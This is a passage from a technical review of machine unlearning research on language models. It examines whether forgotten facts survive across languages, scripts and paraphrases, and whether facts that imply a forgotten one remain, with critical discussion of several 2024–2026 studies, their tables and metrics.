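One news question was what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted. The original model answered 6.5%, relying on words that included "rise" and "Scotland". After unlearning, it answered 7% and no longer relied on those words. Zhang and colleagues infer that unlearning works by breaking the association between such words and the answer, and that much of the knowledge survives. This would fit the view that training acts on particular routes to a fact, although their study doesn't test the softmax mechanism.

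Zhang and colleagues compute the key tokens for whatever answer the model gives, which weakens the inference. When the answer changes from 6.5% to 7%, the key tokens may change for that reason alone, so the shift could be a result of forgetting rather than its cause. The gap also varies widely. On the news articles, it was 57 percentage points for NPO with ordinary training on retained texts, but 10 for RMU. It was small on the hazardous biology questions, a result they attribute to the multiple-choice format.

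Their better evidence that knowledge survives is that changing only the prompt recovered 31% to 54% of the forgotten answers on average, depending on the material. Some of these will be lucky guesses, since the method makes several attempts at each question and the biology questions are multiple choice. But randomly sampling answers from the same models, which also allows several attempts, recovered only 15% to 34%.

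## Whether forgetting carries over to other languages

Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of TOFU's invented authors, has won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, used GradDiff to make an eight-billion-parameter model unlearn him in English. The model then made up a "Pearl of the Persia award" when they asked about his awards in English, but still named the Prix Goncourt when they asked in French.

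Translating a question changes nearly every word, so forgetting that is tied to specific wording should weaken in other languages. How much it weakens depends on the language in which the model learned the fact and on the languages of the forget set, the question, and the answer.

Two early studies found that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. Choi, Min and Choo (2024) reported that this leaves private information exposed in languages with little training data. Lu and Koehn (2025) found that false claims a model had learned in one language spread to others, and that unlearning them in English alone did not remove them from every language.

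### What the model could answer before unlearning

A model may fail a translated question because it never knew the answer in that language. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by translating TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and teaching the facts to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in one language at a time. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 100 by whether the reply and the recorded answer imply each other. After learning the facts in English, the Qwen model scored 93 on English questions but 10 to 15 in the other four languages.

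Much of the difficulty models have with questions in other languages lies in producing the answer in that language. Xiang and colleagues tested models that had not yet unlearned anything. When they asked questions in German, telling the model to reply in English raised its score by 61 points, from 11 to 72. The model could evidently find the fact from a German question but usually failed to state it in German. The same instruction added 27 to 30 points for questions in Chinese, Russian and Turkish. A low score on a translated question after unlearning is therefore little evidence of forgetting unless it is compared with the score before unlearning.

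### Facts learned in several languages

The problem largely disappears if the model first learns the facts in every test language. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues taught a model TOFU in ten languages, then made it unlearn two authors in one language at a time. The table shows how much of their original probability the recorded answers kept after unlearning in English.

| Language of the question and answer | GradDiff | NPO |
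|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 26% |
| French | 25% | 71% |
| Indonesian | 30% | 80% |
| Korean | 32% | 74% |
| Russian | 50% | 84% |
| Japanese | 63% | 90% |
| Hebrew | 66% | 88% |
| Arabic | 69% | 92% |
| Farsi | 72% | 95% |
| Hindi | 88% | 98% |

NPO had removed less in English to begin with, so the columns do not show which method carries over better. GradDiff's zero is also lower than forgetting alone would produce, since a model that had never seen the answers would still give them some probability. Still, both methods affected much the same languages, with a correlation of 0.91 between their full results for all ten unlearning languages.

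Similarity between languages only partly explains how forgetting carries over. Unlearning in one language had more effect on languages with similar sentence structure, but the correlation was at most 0.40, which accounts for at most about 16% of the variation. Unlearning in English affected Korean more than Russian, even though Russian, unlike Korean, belongs to the same language family as English.

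Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also report that some effects are stronger in one direction. With a version of GradDiff that adds a term to keep the model close to its original behaviour, unlearning in English left 38% of the probability in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left 20% in English. The figures were 50% and 46% with plain GradDiff, and 84% and 85% with NPO, so this asymmetry depends on the method. Between English and French, GradDiff on average left 25% in French after unlearning in English and 33% in English after unlearning in French, so unlearning in English had a slightly larger effect on the other language. Their example of the Prix Goncourt suggests the opposite. After unlearning in French, the model gave a wrong answer in English and repeated fragments of the author's name in French.

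Xiang and colleagues got a similar result with models that had learned the facts in three languages. They unlearned the facts with DPO, which favours refusals. The table gives average scores for a model that had learned the facts in English, Chinese and Russian.

| Unlearned in | English score | Chinese score | Russian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 97 | 97 | 87 |
| English | 4 | 88 | 83 |
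| Chinese | 87 | 10 | 85 |
| Russian | 88 | 92 | 24 |
| English and Chinese | 0 | 5 | 71 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 2 |

After unlearning in English, this model could still give nearly all of the facts in Chinese and Russian, so testing it only in English would wrongly suggest that they were gone. With other combinations of languages, less of the knowledge survived. In a model that had learned the facts in English, German and Russian, for example, unlearning in English cut the German score from 92 to 45.

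A developer might instead want a model to forget something in one language only. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested six unlearning methods on both goals, using facts from Wikipedia that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had learned in ten languages. With all six methods, forgetting was incomplete when it was supposed to cover every language, and it spread to other languages when it was supposed to stay in one. They present the one-language goal as a stress test of control and don't claim that a model that forgets in only one language has lost the knowledge.

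By contrast, when Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained a model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invite a stereotype about a nationality, it chose fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. The model had learned these associations in pretraining. Because the test was multiple choice with "Unknown" among the options, the model may have learned to choose that option in general. Consistent with this, it also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions when the training objective had no term to prevent it.

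### Facts learned in one language

Xiang and colleagues also unlearned facts that the model had learned in only one language. Each row below shows how the score in that language changed after unlearning in each of the five languages. The figures are averages over five randomly chosen groups of authors.

| Learned and asked in | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
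|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

The Turkish row is surprising. Before unlearning, the model scored only 11 when asked in English about facts it had learned in Turkish, but unlearning those facts in English still cut its Turkish score by 55 points, more than half.

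Xiang and colleagues attribute this to a shared internal representation of meaning. An English question activates much the same representation as its Turkish translation, even if the model can't turn the result into an English answer, so unlearning on the English question affects the Turkish one too. As evidence, they found that language pairs with larger gains from replying in the learned language also tended to affect each other more in unlearning, with a correlation of 0.50 over 20 pairs.

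They also suggest that unlearning in languages with a lot of pretraining data, which they take to be English and Chinese, has the strongest effect on other languages. The table supports this for English but not for Chinese, which had less effect than German on facts learned in English, Russian or Turkish. Script may also matter, since unlearning in English had a large effect on German and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet, and little or none on Russian and Chinese. An author's name may look much the same in English, German and Turkish questions, so a model that had learned to react to the name would produce this pattern. The experiment does not test the effect of the name separately from the rest of the question.

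Xiang and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors for the same question before and after unlearning, layer by layer. The vectors stayed close in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones, which prepare the model's output. Vectors for the same question in different languages also stayed about as well aligned as before unlearning. They conclude that unlearning mostly changes how the model expresses a fact. In further tests, they reversed much of the suppression.

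The layer comparison alone is weaker evidence, because two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still differ in the part that encodes the fact. In this model, even unrelated questions had very similar vectors. A second analysis of the same vectors clearly separated the two models on Chinese questions by layer 10, which fits poorly with the idea that only the late layers change.

### A test in 174 languages

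Skow and colleagues tested far more languages than the other studies. They taught TOFU to copies of three small models, each copy in one of 27 languages, and then unlearned a tenth of TOFU's authors in that same language. They stopped every method at the same level of forgetting in that language. They tested 174 combinations of language and script, leaving out those in which the model had little access to the facts before unlearning, which solves the problem of the missing baseline.

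The table shows the share of learned knowledge that unlearning removed. A share of 100% matches the retain-only model. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO.

| Method | Question and answer in the trained language | Only the question translated | Question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% |
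| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% |

Translating the question alone made little difference, but translating the answer as well brought back much more of the forgotten material with SimNPO and RMU. The forget loss lowers the probability of particular answer words, and a translated answer uses different ones. Forgetting carried over to the most languages with GradDiff, but its score of 111% means the translated answers were less likely than in a model that never learned them, which may be a sign of general damage.

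The averages also hide large differences between languages. In the language where unlearning worked least well for each model, RMU left 75% of the knowledge, SimNPO 49% and GradDiff 26%. With RMU, that language was Russian for 27 of 70 models and English for ten, so weak unlearning isn't confined to languages with little training data.

These results look better than those of Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, whose model kept most of its knowledge in most other languages, probably mainly because the models learned the facts differently. In the 174-language test, a model had learned each fact in a single language and could use it in other languages only by carrying it over. Skow and colleagues also trained models on the same facts in six languages. When these models unlearned with SimNPO in one language, they kept on average 72% to 88% of the knowledge in the other five, compared with 18%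 for models that had learned the facts in only one. The two experiments used different test languages, but the large gap suggests that unlearning in one language can remove much of the knowledge a model carries over from that language to others, and far less of what it learned in the others separately.

### Why translated questions rarely leaked in one test

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found a more reassuring result in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU in English, used four methods to make it unlearn two of the dataset's fictitious authors, and translated the 40 questions about them into seven languages. Only 33 of the 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, between 2.5% and 5% in French, 2.5% in Chinese, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

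Gupta and colleagues measured leak rates only in the unlearned models, so the rates don't show how many of these questions the model could have answered before unlearning. Skow and colleagues taught the same facts to the same Llama model and found that knowledge from one language became reasonably accessible in only 30% of the others, compared with about 65% for the other two models they tested. Spanish, French and German were among the six languages in which Llama gained the most, and they also had the three highest leak rates in Gupta and colleagues' results. Most of the zero leak rates may therefore reflect facts that the model could never express in the languages concerned. If it could have answered 10% of the questions before unlearning, a leak rate of 2.95% would mean that it could still answer almost 30% of those.

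The scoring also casts doubt on the results. Gupta and colleagues counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, a threshold they had not checked against human judgment. When Xiang and colleagues compared ROUGE with human verdicts on English, Chinese and German replies, the two agreed in only 62% to 68% of cases. Their own scoring method agreed with people in 85% to 93%, depending on the language. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues dropped ROUGE because it works poorly for languages such as Arabic and Farsi. Oddly, Gupta and colleagues found the same leak rate in each language for all four unlearning methods, apart from one extra French reply. This could happen if a few questions produced high word overlap regardless of what the model had forgotten.

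The result shows that a model that learned a fact about a person in English will rarely give the answer when asked a plain question in Hindi. It is weak evidence about models that read about the same person in several languages. In tests of such models, Xiang and colleagues found that nearly all the facts could survive unlearning.

### The same language in another script or sentence form

Even within one language, unlearning can fail when a question is written in a different script. Skow and colleagues trained a model to unlearn facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers in the usual Devanagari script. One question asked which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. The probability of the answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when it was in Devanagari.

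A larger test with 318 facts, two methods and two model families confirmed the pattern in both directions. Unlearning suppressed the answers much more when the training and test questions used the same script. The words are the same in both scripts but the tokens differ, so this is direct evidence that the forgetting was tied to the written form of the question.

Skow and colleagues also rewrote the English questions using their 25 types of paraphrase, one of which leaves the question unchanged as a control. The types fall into seven groups, including changes in word form, vocabulary and sentence structure. Not every type suits every question, and GPT-5.4 produced 52,916 paraphrases in total. To rank the types, they compared pairs of paraphrases of the same question and recorded which one led the model to assign the correct answer a higher probability.

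Paraphrases that change modal verbs ranked first for all three models, with a win rate of 68% after unlearning with SimNPO. But their win rate was 78% before unlearning, so these questions were already easier, and unlearning reduced their advantage. Unlearning raised the win rates of other types, from 55% to 59% for paraphrases that move information into or out of a subordinate clause, and from 54% to 58% for those that switch between a question, a statement and a command. These shifts are small, and some types applied to fewer than 30 questions. In one example, "Tell me the full name of the author" produced a probability of 0.83 for the correct answer after unlearning, compared with 0.62 for a version that began "What is the full name" and put the birth date before the place.

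### Removing what the languages share

If a model uses the same internal representation of a fact across languages, an unlearning method could try to remove that representation directly. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested one such method, UNLEARN, which they had developed earlier. It looks for the directions in parameter space that the model uses for the forget set, separates them from those it needs for other tasks, and removes them. They compared it with six other methods on TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, including Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters.

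UNLEARN was the only method to pass TOFU's statistical test, which requires a value above 0.1, on three multilingual models, Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23. After UNLEARN was applied in English, Llama 3 scored 0.26 in English, 0.20 in Spanish and 0.25 in Italian. It failed in Hindi with 0.04 but passed with 0.17 when the Hindi was written in Latin letters. Unlearning in Spanish did not carry over to Hindi in either script.

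On these three models, the other methods had failed the test in English as well, so the comparison with them shows less about languages than it seems to. FLAT, the best of them on Llama 3, came close to passing in English with 0.08 but dropped to almost zero in Spanish, so its forgetting clearly weakened. Language made no difference for gradient ascent, which had destroyed the model's general abilities. UNLEARN also had side effects: after unlearning in English, the combined score for retained abilities fell by 3% in English, 14% in Spanish and 31% in Hindi, where UNLEARN also failed the forgetting test. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports figures from the same experiment, so it doesn't add independent support.

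Lizzo and Heck then divided the directions UNLEARN had found into a part common to all the languages and a remainder for each language. Removing the common part made the model pass the forgetting test in every language, with little loss of other abilities. Removing one language's remainder caused forgetting mainly in that language. These results are stronger evidence for a shared representation than a comparison of internal vectors, because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect. But finding the common part requires the forget set in every language, so the experiment doesn't show that a forget set in one language is enough.

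### Choosing which languages to train on

A simpler remedy is to translate the forget set and train on several languages together. Lizzo and Heck found that training on all but one of their languages improved forgetting in the remaining one in every case. Skow and colleagues measured the drawbacks by applying SimNPO to models that had learned the facts in six languages. A language model judged whether each reply gave the whole answer and whether it was gibberish.

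| Languages in the forget set | Replies that gave the whole answer | Gibberish | Average fall in the probability of retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55% | 3% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 20% | 13% | 0.105 |
| All six | 14% | 17% | 0.130 |

Training on all six languages prevented the most leaks but also produced the most gibberish. It damaged retained answers no more than training on English alone did. Training on the best three languages came close to training on all six, but Skow and colleagues found those three by trying every combination, which a developer would rather avoid.

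Their method COVER predicts a good set from ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the deletion request. It takes examples in one language $s$ and their translations in another language $t$, and compares the model's internal vectors for them. If $a(i,j)$ is the similarity between example $i$ in the first language and example $j$ in the second, the margin over $n$ examples is

$$M_{s\to t} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(i,i) - \max_{j\neq i} a(i,j)\right]$$

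A large margin means that the model represents a sentence much more like its own translation than like any other sentence. For a set of training languages $S$, the simplest version of COVER takes the largest margin that any member offers for each remaining language and averages these over the remaining languages $T$:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max_{s\in S} M_{s\to t}$$

In an invented example, English has margins of 0.4 for Hindi and 0.1 for Swahili, and Arabic has 0.3 for both. Together they score $(0.4+0.3)/2 = 0.35$, because English covers Hindi and Arabic covers Swahili. Two languages that are both good only for Hindi would score lower. Such overlap could explain why combining the three languages that work best alone did not reliably give the best set. A second version of COVER uses the results of earlier unlearning runs to weigh six such measures, but on new TOFU requests it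 chose the same languages as the simple formula for two of the three models.

On those requests, COVER's choice left 8% to 27% less residual access in the untrained languages than an average set of three. For Llama, it did no better than reusing the best set from an earlier request, and it did much worse on one of the two requests. In a test on generated replies, models trained on COVER's choice still gave the whole answer in about a quarter of cases, compared with 27% to 29% for a few other sets of three. On news articles with human translations, the reduction in residual access was only 6% for one model and 3% for another when the prompt came from the start of the article, and 2% and 1% when it came from the middle.

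## Whether facts that imply the forgotten one must go too

A model that no longer states a fact in any wording or language may still hold other facts that imply it. Several studies have measured how much of this knowledge survives unlearning, and what else a model loses when a developer removes it. Researchers disagree about whether it should be removed.

### Deductive closure and minimal sets

Wu and colleagues, who proposed deep unlearning, define it using the set of facts $K$ that a model knows and a set of rules $R$ for deducing new facts from old ones. One rule is that if a woman's husband is a child's father, the child is hers:

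$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \land (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

The deductive closure $\Omega(K,R)$ contains every fact in $K$ and everything that follows from them by the rules, in any number of steps. If unlearning removes a set of facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

A model that forgets everything also meets this condition, so Wu and colleagues define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing the whole set blocks every deduction of the target, but if the model keeps any fact in the set, the target can still be deduced.

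Suppose a model knows ten facts. The target is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Wyatt's mother is Camila, that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. The other six facts are about jobs and birthplaces. The fact about Wyatt's mother implies the target by itself, while the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father imply it together. This gives two minimal sets:

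- the target, Wyatt's mother and Camila's husband
- the target, Wyatt's mother and Wyatt's father

Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model has kept. If $U^*$ is a minimal set, then

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*}\frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

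Now suppose that unlearning removes the target, Camila's husband and Camila's job. This removes two of the three facts in one minimal set and one of the three in the other, so recall is 2/3. Of the seven facts outside the better-matching set, six remain, so accuracy is 6/7, or about 0.86. Both scores look fairly good, but a user can still learn the target by asking who Wyatt's mother is. Whenever recall is below 1, the target can still be deduced from the facts that remain in the model, because blocking every deduction requires removing at least one whole minimal set.

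Finding the best-matching set can take too much computation in a large family. Wu and colleagues instead generate sets at random and remove the unnecessary facts from each. For more than half of the facts in their dataset, this produced 6 to 17 different minimal sets.

### Deleting one fact from an invented family

Wu and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, EDU-RELAT, because they found too many gaps in existing knowledge bases of real facts. A knowledge base might list country B as a neighbour of country A, for example, but not the reverse. EDU-RELAT, which some later papers call Eval-DU, has 100 invented people, 400 facts about family relationships, 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules.

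They fine-tuned four models on these facts and made each model forget a single family relationship, repeating this for 55 relationships. They used gradient ascent, NPO, the task-vector method and Who's Harry Potter, which trains a copy of the model heavily on the target and then makes the original less likely to produce whatever the copy is more likely to produce. Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it unlearns. The table gives the average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

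| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2, which still erased 23% of the model's other facts, about 160 in all, to remove one. With weaker settings that kept accuracy at 0.8 or more, gradient ascent's average recall was only 0.75 on Llama 2 and 0.73 on Llama 3. Forgetting only the target fact was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of accuracy.

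The table probably understates how much a model loses through full deep unlearning. When a minimal set has five or more facts, a model can reach a recall of 0.8 and still keep one of them, which leaves the target deducible. Some targets in EDU-RELAT require removing more than ten facts.

In another respect, the test is harsh on the methods. They trained only on the target, without a retain set, so the supporting facts could disappear only if the damage happened to spread to them. The results therefore show that these methods don't reliably remove supporting facts as a side effect. The test didn't measure what a developer would lose by listing those facts and training on them directly. The damage was also uneven. At a recall of 0.8 or more, gradient ascent on the two Llama models preserved over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

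Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because they better understand how facts are connected. The accuracy figures fit this, but the recall of the task-vector method does not. At an accuracy of at least 0.8, its recall was 0.61 and 0.49 on the two small models and 0.58 and 0.48 on the two large ones. The models also differ in much more than size.

As published, two of the ten rules for deducing that someone is a person's child also count the child's husband or wife as that person's child, so some minimal sets may contain facts that wouldn't imply the forgotten one in a real family.

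### How a judge infers real facts

Many real inferences are less certain than these rules, so in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* Wei and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead of the rules. They chose 200 targets each for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B from YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph with over a million facts.

To find what the model still knows about a target, a program starts from its subject and asks the model about possible links to nearby entities in YAGO. The model answers "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". The program keeps a link if the answer is "Yes" and the entropy of the three probabilities is at most 1:

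$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.57, which passes, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 1.37, which does not. The program repeats this from each new entity, up to three links from the subject. The links it keeps form the supporting subgraph.

The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, receives the subgraph and the model's confidence in each fact. It rates from 0 to 5 how strongly they support the target, and is told not to use outside knowledge. The unlearning effectiveness score is the average relative drop in this rating. For example, a target whose rating falls from 5 to 2 after unlearning scores 0.6.

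In one case, the target fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of this fact from 0.25 to 1.13, so the model was no longer confident in it. But the model still linked the firm to the company Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target fact from these two facts. This evidence is rather weak, since an architecture firm's link to a company does not show that the firm designed a particular building the company owns.

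Wei and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model, method, training format and type of fine-tuning. In most of them, the effectiveness score was at least 20% lower when the judge received the supporting subgraph than when it received only the target, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. These percentages can exaggerate the problem, because many runs had barely unlearned the target. In one, the score fell from 0.027 to 0.007, a 74% drop.

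In the 12 runs that scored at least 0.5 on the target alone, including the supporting subgraph lowered the score by 0.13 on average. The table shows four of these runs and one that scored below 0.5. NegGrad+ is another name for GradDiff, and SCRUB uses a copy of the original model as a teacher to balance forgetting against retention.

| Model, method and training format | Score, target alone | Score, supporting subgraph | Nearby answers unchanged |
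|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, NPO, questions | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% |
| Llama 3, SCRUB, questions | 0.96 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5, NegGrad+, sentences | 0.70 | 0.53 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, SCRUB, questions | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5, NPO, sentences | 0.39 | 0.24 | 94% |

Only two of the 12 runs left at least 80% of the model's answers about nearby facts unchanged. Training on questions in the same format as the test produced the highest scores. Since the right answer to a question about a target or supporting fact is "Yes", a model that stopped saying "Yes" would seem to have forgotten both. Wei and colleagues also suspect that this training acts on the output "Yes" and causes abrupt changes in behaviour.

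One argument is that a model which keeps most nearby facts also keeps most of the supporting ones, so the target fact can still be inferred. This describes Qwen2.5 better than Llama 3. In more than half of the Llama runs that preserved at least 80% of nearby answers, the model kept fewer than half of the original supporting facts.

The judge appears fairly reliable. Wei and colleagues inspected its reasoning on 50 subgraphs and found no use of outside facts, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. The judge sometimes missed inferences that took several steps, and the students missed connections in subgraphs of 50 to 100 facts. But prior knowledge of who designed Brookfield Place may lead a judge to rate the evidence as stronger, even if its written reasoning never mentions that knowledge.

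### Removing enough facts to break every path

A developer could remove the whole set of supporting facts, but this removes more than is needed to block the inference. *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, from September 2026, presents DUMIC, a method that looks for a smaller set to remove. In one of its examples, from Harry Potter, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly.

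DUMIC first searches for paths of facts from Ron to Ginny by prompting the model about Ron and then about each person or thing in its answers. It also decodes names from the model's middle layers, which may contain relevant entities missing from the answers. Next, a language model checks whether the facts on each path together support the target, and DUMIC discards facts to which the original model assigns low confidence. Finally, DUMIC chooses which facts to remove by finding a minimum cut, a set of facts that breaks every remaining path with the lowest total model confidence.

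Suppose the model's confidence in the four parent facts is as follows:

| Parent | Is Ron's parent | Is Ginny's parent |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Molly | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each row is a path from Ron to Ginny, so the method has to remove one fact from each. Of the possible choices, it removes the facts about Ginny's two parents, which have the lowest total confidence, $0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3$. The model keeps the facts about Ron's parents but loses those about Ginny's. The method treats confidence as a measure of a fact's value, although a low-confidence fact may still be useful.

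The experiments tested five unlearning methods on two models with about 30 billion parameters each, using 100 targets from Harry Potter for each model. The table gives averages over the five methods. The effectiveness score here measures how far the model has lost confidence in the supporting paths. Wei and colleagues use the same name for a different measure.

| Model and facts removed | Effectiveness score | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
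|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, targets only | 0.76 | 89% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5, targets and whole subgraphs | 0.95 | 67% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5, targets and minimum cuts | 0.92 | 79% | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4, targets only | 0.41 | 92% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4, targets and whole subgraphs | 0.80 | 39% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4, targets and minimum cuts | 0.63 | 90% | 0.70 |

Before unlearning, the reasoning scores were 0.90 for Qwen3.5 and 0.81 for Gemma 4. On both models, the minimum cut broke more paths than training on the targets alone and did less damage than removing whole subgraphs. Removing whole subgraphs with gradient ascent or NPO reduced Gemma's reasoning score to zero. The effectiveness score of 1.00 in those runs means little, because a path also counts as broken when the model answers wrongly.

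Training on the targets alone already scored 0.76 on Qwen3.5. This may be partly because the researchers chose the targets with the most supporting paths, and some of those targets probably supported others.

The method can only break the paths it finds. Decoding names from the middle layers raised the share of targets with at least one usable path from 91% to 96% on Qwen3.5 and from 76% to 93% on Gemma 4. But when the researchers increased the number of targets on Qwen3.5 from 50 to 200, DUMIC's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73. They think the search may have missed more of the paths to the added targets.

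### When the model makes the inference itself

In these experiments, the unlearned model only answers questions about single facts. Logical rules, a judge or a search program then determine what follows from those facts. Another way to test inference is to ask the model a question that takes several steps to answer. The forgotten fact is then usually one of the steps, not the conclusion, as in the one-step inferences of Wang and colleagues and the indirect questions in SUITE.

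*Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model trained to forget a fact can still answer questions that depend on it. For example, a model trained to forget that Elon Musk is Tesla's chief executive is asked where Tesla's chief executive was born. The questions take two to four steps, and at least one step of each relies on a forgotten fact. On Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning combined with ordinary training on retained facts cut the rate at which the model gave the forgotten facts from 99% to about 66%, but the rate at which it answered the multi-step questions only fell from 98% to between 88% and 90%. On the smaller Phi-3.5, the rate for forgotten facts fell from 89% to between 35% and 39%, while the rate for multi-step questions stayed at 81% or more.

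Llama retained two thirds of the facts it was supposed to forget, so it could, unsurprisingly, still answer most of the longer questions. The Phi result is stronger, but a model can also reach the right answer without the missing fact. In one example, the model had to name the continent of the French rugby team Castres Olympique's home country. Even before unlearning, it misidentified the country as the United Kingdom but still answered "Europe".

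Choi and colleagues propose a filter called MUNCH. GPT-4o splits a question into single-step questions, the original model answers each one, and the unlearned model scores how likely each answer is. If any answer scores too low, the system declines to respond. On Llama, the filter cut accuracy on the target questions to about 7%, but it also cut accuracy on longer questions about retained facts from 93–95% to 81–86%. The filter removes nothing more from the unlearned model's parameters, and the developer has to keep running the original model, which still contains the forgotten facts.

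*GONE* also found that forgetting was weaker on longer questions. After NPO on Llama 3, the forgetting score was 0.64 for direct questions and 0.41 for questions of two or three steps, compared with 0.07 and 0.11 before unlearning. The paper's own method, NEDS, adds ordinary training on up to ten facts closely related to each target, and it scored 1.00 on both kinds of question. Its score for retained facts was 0.70, down from 0.73 in the original model. The retained facts in this test are more than three links from the forgotten answer and do not lead to it. This keeps them from interfering with the forgetting test, but it means the benchmark can't measure the harm from losing facts that imply the target.

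Most of these questions follow a chain in which each step's answer leads to the next. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, from August 2026, also tests five other types of inference. It measures forget quality, the percentage by which unlearning lowers the model's accuracy on each type. The table groups five of the benchmark's six methods and averages results over three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. PALU is the method of Zhai and colleagues that evens out the leading candidate tokens, and attention shifting reduces a model's attention to important words in the forget texts.

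| Type of question | Example | Gradient ascent, NPO and task vector | PALU and attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Which country was Louis Joseph a citizen of? | 52% | 40% |
| Chain | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | 56% | 27% |
| Rule applied to a case | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? | 51% | 16% |
| Alias | A question that uses another name for the subject | 43% | 54% |
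| Shared property | What do the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 56% | 53% |
| Elimination | If the Minister is not Scrimgeour, who is it? | 23% | 61% |
| Reasoning backwards | If all of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and X does not, what follows? | 52% | 10% |

How much inference weakens forgetting depends on the method. With gradient ascent, NPO and the task-vector method, forgetting was clearly weaker only on elimination questions, though it was also somewhat weaker with aliases. PALU and attention shifting did worst on rule and backward-reasoning questions, where some models' accuracy even rose after unlearning.

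Some of these differences probably come from the questions themselves. Someone who knows nothing about Dumbledore can answer the backward question in the table by logic alone. Elimination questions may leave few plausible answers, which makes guessing easier.

### The objection from retraining

A defender of the retain-only standard can object that deep unlearning requires more than retraining would achieve. In the example with ten facts, a model retrained without the target would know the other nine. Its accuracy would be 1, but the target would be the only fact in either minimal set that it didn't know, so its recall would be only 1/3 and even perfect retraining would fail by Wu and colleagues' definition.

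Deep unlearning also removes true and harmless facts. To hide that Wyatt is Camila's child, a developer has to delete who his mother is, and also either Camila's marriage to Xavier or the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father. Xavier may not object to people knowing any of this. When facts are densely connected, there may be no obvious place to stop deleting. Choi and colleagues warn that removing such knowledge through training could have catastrophic consequences because all knowledge may be connected, and they leave open how many steps of inference unlearning should cover.

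The objection applies to facts that imply the target, but not to questions that use the target as a step. A model that had never learned who runs Tesla couldn't use that fact to work out where the company's chief executive was born. Under both the retain-only standard and deep unlearning, the model should fail such questions, provided that it had no other way to learn or guess the answer.

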